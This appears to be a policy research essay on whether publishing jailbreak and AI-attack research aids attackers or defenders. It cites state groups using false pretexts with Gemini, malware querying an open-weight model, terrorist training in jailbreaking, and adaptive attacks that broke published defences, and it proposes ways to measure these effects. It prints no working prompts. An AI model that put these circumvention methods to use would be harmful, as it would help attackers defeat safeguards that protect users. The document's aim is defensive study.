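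Attackers can avoid both problems with an open-weight model. In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, was attacking Ukraine with malware that queried a model called Qwen2.5-Coder for commands to copy documents. It was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The requests were for ordinary computer commands, so the hackers didn't need a jailbreak. But they accessed the model through a hosting service, Hugging Face, probably with stolen access keys, so the company could cut them off. It could not have done so if they had run the model on their own machine.

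The table sorts the cases by where the technique came from:

| Origin of the technique | Observed use | What it says about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Companies and researchers copying models by querying them | Published methods probably helped, though many companies could have worked them out |
| Prompts shared by hobbyists | State groups pasting public prompts into Gemini; criminal services selling access to jailbroken models | Attackers do copy them, with mixed success |
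| Public security tools and collections | Hexstrike, Strix and the vulnerability collection on GitHub | Attackers use them, but might have built or found substitutes |
| Attackers' own pretexts | Posing as students, competitors or professional testers | Very little |
| Open-weight models | APT28's document-stealing malware | Nothing about publishing attacks, because no jailbreak was needed |

### Boko Haram and the Russian criminals

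Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that jailbreaks already do harm. They write that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

The first claim comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published in July 2026. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They said both of the group's factions had set up AI units. The Islamic State had reportedly offered training in prompting and jailbreaking since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders to get around safety filters.

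ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the armed group's members used AI to help build bombs, maintain stolen firearms and work out how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles. Some of this might not have required a jailbreak, because a question about motorcycles and trenches could easily pass as innocent. But ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as also finding that "users have successfully circumvented some safeguards".

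Sources disagree about when the study's interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If so, they were describing models from 2024 or earlier, whichever interview dates are right. The study is therefore strong evidence that a terrorist group organised itself to get past safeguards, but weaker evidence that it could get past those of a model released in 2026.

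It also can't show whether publication helped. An instructor could have learned from a hobbyist's post, from a paper or by trial and error, and a fighter who attended the course may not know which. Developers could check some of this by searching old records for prompts that match public ones, if they can identify the group's accounts.

In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich asks developers to test their safeguards against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". A safeguard that stops a lone user's first attempt may fail against such a group, because one member who finds a way through can teach the rest. Withholding a paper would not stop techniques from spreading privately within the group.

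The claim about Russian criminals is much less detailed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give it half a sentence and don't say which criminals, which model or what kind of jailbreak, so it doesn't help us decide whether publishing jailbreaks leads to crime. The Russian-aligned campaign in Anthropic's report doesn't confirm the claim, because that campaign was espionage.

A third case shows why it is worth checking the original source, since anyone who counted attacks from the early headlines would have recorded a research project as a crime. Researchers at New York University wrote a prototype of AI-powered ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, and uploaded a sample to a malware-scanning site. The security company ESET found the sample and announced in August 2025 that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine cited the discovery straight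 after saying that cybercriminals were adept at getting past safeguards. Google's November 2025 report lists the program as a proof of concept.

### Whether attackers use academic methods

Before chatbots became popular, most academic attacks on AI were mathematical. A researcher with access to an image classifier could compute its gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. The researcher could then use them to alter an image so that the classifier mislabeled it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that criminals seldom used this method.

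In one case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked at phishing websites that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. The fraudsters had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which worked well enough and required no knowledge of the model. The researchers also observed that companies place several layers of defence around a model, so an attack that gets past the model may still fail. They wanted other researchers to consider the resources an attack requires and whether a real attacker would choose it.

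Four years later, most of the evidence still fits. The state groups in Google's reports lied to Gemini about who they were. Criminals attacked the ordinary software around AI systems, for example by tampering with packages that AI developers install. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported no direct attacks by state-backed groups on its frontier models.

That edition also describes a large exception. Google had blocked frequent attempts at model extraction, which academics have studied for about a decade. Companies and researchers were trying to copy the model's abilities, which has a commercial value that fooling an image classifier usually lacks. Another exception is Fruitshell, a publicly available hacking tool that contains prompts meant to confuse AI-based security products. Google has seen attackers use it in real operations.

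Language models have also made academic work easier to use. A gradient attack on an image classifier takes mathematical skill and often access to the model, while many jailbreaks are plain text that a reader can paste. When an attack requires code, a coding agent can write much of it from the paper. Researchers therefore can't assume that attackers will ignore a method in 2026 just because they ignored a harder one in 2022.

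Another, less comfortable explanation for the pattern is that attackers use simple methods because they work. When a developer blocks the obvious pretexts, a determined attacker has more reason to read the literature. Academic attacks could therefore become more dangerous as safeguards improve, first for the models with the best safeguards, which tend to be the most capable.

### How long a published jailbreak keeps working

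Five of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could have found it as easily as anyone else, so publication alone did not lead to a quick repair in 2023.

The copied prompts in Google's January 2025 report had stopped working on Gemini or had never worked on it. By 2026 a motivated developer could block a technique faster, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 technique in under three weeks.

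The ideas behind the prompts last longer than the prompts themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A developer that blocks each prompt as it appears can stay exposed to new combinations of known techniques. The other two models resisted, which suggests this exposure isn't inevitable.

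A single figure for the "lifetime" of a jailbreak would hide these differences:

| What is public | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| An exact prompt | Weeks to many months, depending on the developer | As long as people keep the old version |
| A general technique | Possibly years, in new variations | As long as people keep the old version |

The ranges for hosted models are rough because they come from a few cases, and nobody has tracked a fixed set of published jailbreaks month by month. A team could do this cheaply by taking 50 prompts from papers and public collections, running them on each new version of the main models, and recording when each one stopped working. The team should also test small variations of each prompt, since a developer may have blocked the exact wording without fixing the weakness.

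This is good news for researchers who want to publish after a delay, as long as the delay lasts until the developer has defended against the technique itself and not just the researchers' examples. They can check this by trying a few prompts the developer has never seen.

### Defences that followed publication

Several defences can be traced to particular published attacks. Within weeks of Zou and colleagues releasing their jailbreak code in 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested simple countermeasures in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The attack added strings that looked like gibberish, so a filter that measured how improbable the text was could catch them. In response, other researchers built attacks that produced readable text, which such a filter is much more likely to let through.

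In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic published an attack on its own models that exploited the very long prompts newer models could accept. Before publishing, it briefed other developers in confidence and put some countermeasures in place. In one test, a method that checked and modified prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic published partly because it thought others would soon find the attack anyway.

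Examples of attacks can also help developers build more general defences. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested methods that generate many variations of a newly observed jailbreak and use them to train a filter. Given one example of each type of attack, the best method reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. Anthropic now lists rapid response, along with classifiers, monitoring and a bug bounty, among its protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

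These results make a strong case for giving developers attack examples, but a weaker one for publishing them. Peng and colleagues' filter would work just as well if developers received the examples by private email. Developers also improve their safeguards after seeing real misuse that nobody has published. Google strengthened Gemini and its classifiers after the cases with false pretexts, and Anthropic updated its classifiers after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse.

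Publishing an attack informs more researchers than a private report does. The researchers who built the gibberish filter didn't work for the companies whose models Zou and colleagues had attacked, so a private report would not have reached them. The same is true of the people who built detectors for tampered CT scans after Mirsky and colleagues' paper. Public attacks therefore seem most useful for starting defensive research outside the affected company, and private reports for getting a particular model repaired.

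### Defences that stronger attacks broke

Published attacks also reveal that some defences never worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven mainly made it hard to compute useful gradients, which stopped standard attacks but left the classifiers easy to fool. Attacks designed for these seven defences broke six completely and one partially.

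The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The earlier tests had mostly used existing attacks, which can't show that a defence is secure, as Carlini had warned. A company that trusted the original numbers might have believed that attackers almost never got through, and so connected a chatbot to its email or payment system.

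This kind of attack paper is among the easiest to justify publishing. Many of the defences existed mainly as research code, so an attack on them endangered few people, and the warning came before companies had built much on them. Publishing an attack on a defence that protects millions of users could endanger more people, so AISI had good reason to brief Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing its attack on their classifiers, and to hold back the code.

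### More papers on attacks than on defences

Attack papers do not seem to have led to a matching amount of defensive research. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, from May 2026, counted the papers of each kind cited in literature reviews. The 16 systematic reviews in its main sample cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a second sample of 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

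The second figure overstates the imbalance. It is an average of the ratios in only 15 of the 21 surveys, and a few very high ratios can pull up such an average. The ratios ranged from about 0.3 to 5.1. Based on the study's averages, the surveys contained roughly 878 attack papers and 557 defence papers in total, or about 1.6 to 1, though some papers may be counted more than once.

The result also depends on which reviews are counted. One review of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see cited 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers. Reviews of a particular defence, such as jailbreak filters, naturally cited more defence papers than attack papers. Eleven of the 16 reviews cited more attacks than defences, so the imbalance doesn't come from a single odd review, but a different selection could easily have produced a ratio of attacks to defences of 1 to 1 or 2 to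 1.

The type of conference matters more than the overall ratio:

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 189 | 90 | 2.10 to 1 |
| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 1.12 to 1 |

USENIX Security had 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper, while NeurIPS had more defence papers than attack papers. A researcher who reads only security conference papers will get a gloomier view of the field than one who reads only NeurIPS papers.

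In the main sample, attack papers began to outnumber defense papers around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. The gap appears to narrow after 2022, but new work takes time to be cited in reviews, so recent papers of both kinds are missing. The count is therefore weak evidence about whether defensive research has caught up since chatbots became popular.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers is an even poorer measure of whether people are safer. Nasr and colleagues showed that one attack can defeat a dozen defences, and a good defence can likewise stop many attacks. Companies also have reason to keep their defences secret, so some of the most useful work is never published. There is no obvious correct ratio either, since a field that still doesn't know how its systems fail may need more attacks than defences for a time.

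The count gives researchers a reason not to assume that a published attack will lead to a defence, especially at security conferences. Anyone who justifies publication by saying that it will help defenders should be able to say who those defenders are and how they are likely to use the paper.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Security companies can study attacks on software because thousands of organisations run sensors that record them. But only the company that runs a hosted model has a record of attempts to jailbreak it, so outsiders see only what that company decides to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases were the most notable, not typical misuse, so they can't show how common any method is.

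Developers also miss many attacks. They found the 832 banned accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, which tend to catch attacks that resemble known ones. Analysts can search for the refusals that failed jailbreaks produce, but a successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, there may be no record to search.

Changes in detection can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a developer bans 100 accounts for using a technique in the month before publication and 150 in the month after, a rise of 50%. Suppose also that it caught 20% of such accounts before the paper and 50% afterwards, because it learned from the paper what to look for. The number of accounts using the technique then actually fell from 500 to 300.

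Few people have a reason to report whether a published attack led to harm. A researcher whose attack led to a crime may never hear of it, and a developer that found such a link might be sued. Researchers also rarely write papers to report that criminals didn't use their earlier attacks. Public evidence therefore consists mostly of some alarming cases and some reassuring statements from companies.

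The hardest problem is that there is no comparison group. AI misuse is growing for many reasons, including better models and lower prices, so a rise in abuse after a paper appears may have nothing to do with the paper. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that attackers of every kind now use AI in some way.

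Developers could estimate the effect of publication from reports they already have, by comparing jailbreaks that researchers later published with similar ones that were kept private. Suppose attempts resembling a published technique rise from 40 to 100 a month, while attempts resembling similar unpublished techniques rise from 40 to 70. The general trend would explain about 30 of the 60 extra attempts, and publication might explain the other 30. The comparison would be imperfect because researchers may publish the jailbreaks they consider least dangerous, but it would be much better than only counting attempts before and after publication.

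A developer has an interest in finding that publication is harmful, because that would justify strict confidentiality agreements, so an independent body would have to check the numbers. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could collect them from several companies without revealing their users' conversations.

### What to record after publication

The researcher and the affected developers should agree on the records before the paper appears, because some of the data must come from the period before publication:

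1. **What became public, and when.** The researcher should give separate dates for the private report, the general description, the code and the prompts. Otherwise nobody can tell which release had an effect.
2. **How long the attack worked.** Someone should run the original prompts and a few new variations on each major model every month, including models whose developers were not told.
3. **How often people tried it.** The developer should search its records from before and after publication with the same detector, and count both accounts and attempts that succeeded.
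4. **What happened to similar techniques that stayed private.** These provide the comparison group.
5. **Where the technique spread.** Useful signs include copies in prompt collections, criminal services that advertise it, and confirmed cases of harm with a note on how investigators linked them to the publication.
6. **What defenders changed.** The record should include the date of each repair, how many harmless requests it blocks, and whether the developer made it because of the private report, the publication or an attack.
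7. **What did not happen.** A year after publication, the researcher should post a short update even if nobody seems to have used the attack or built a defence against it.
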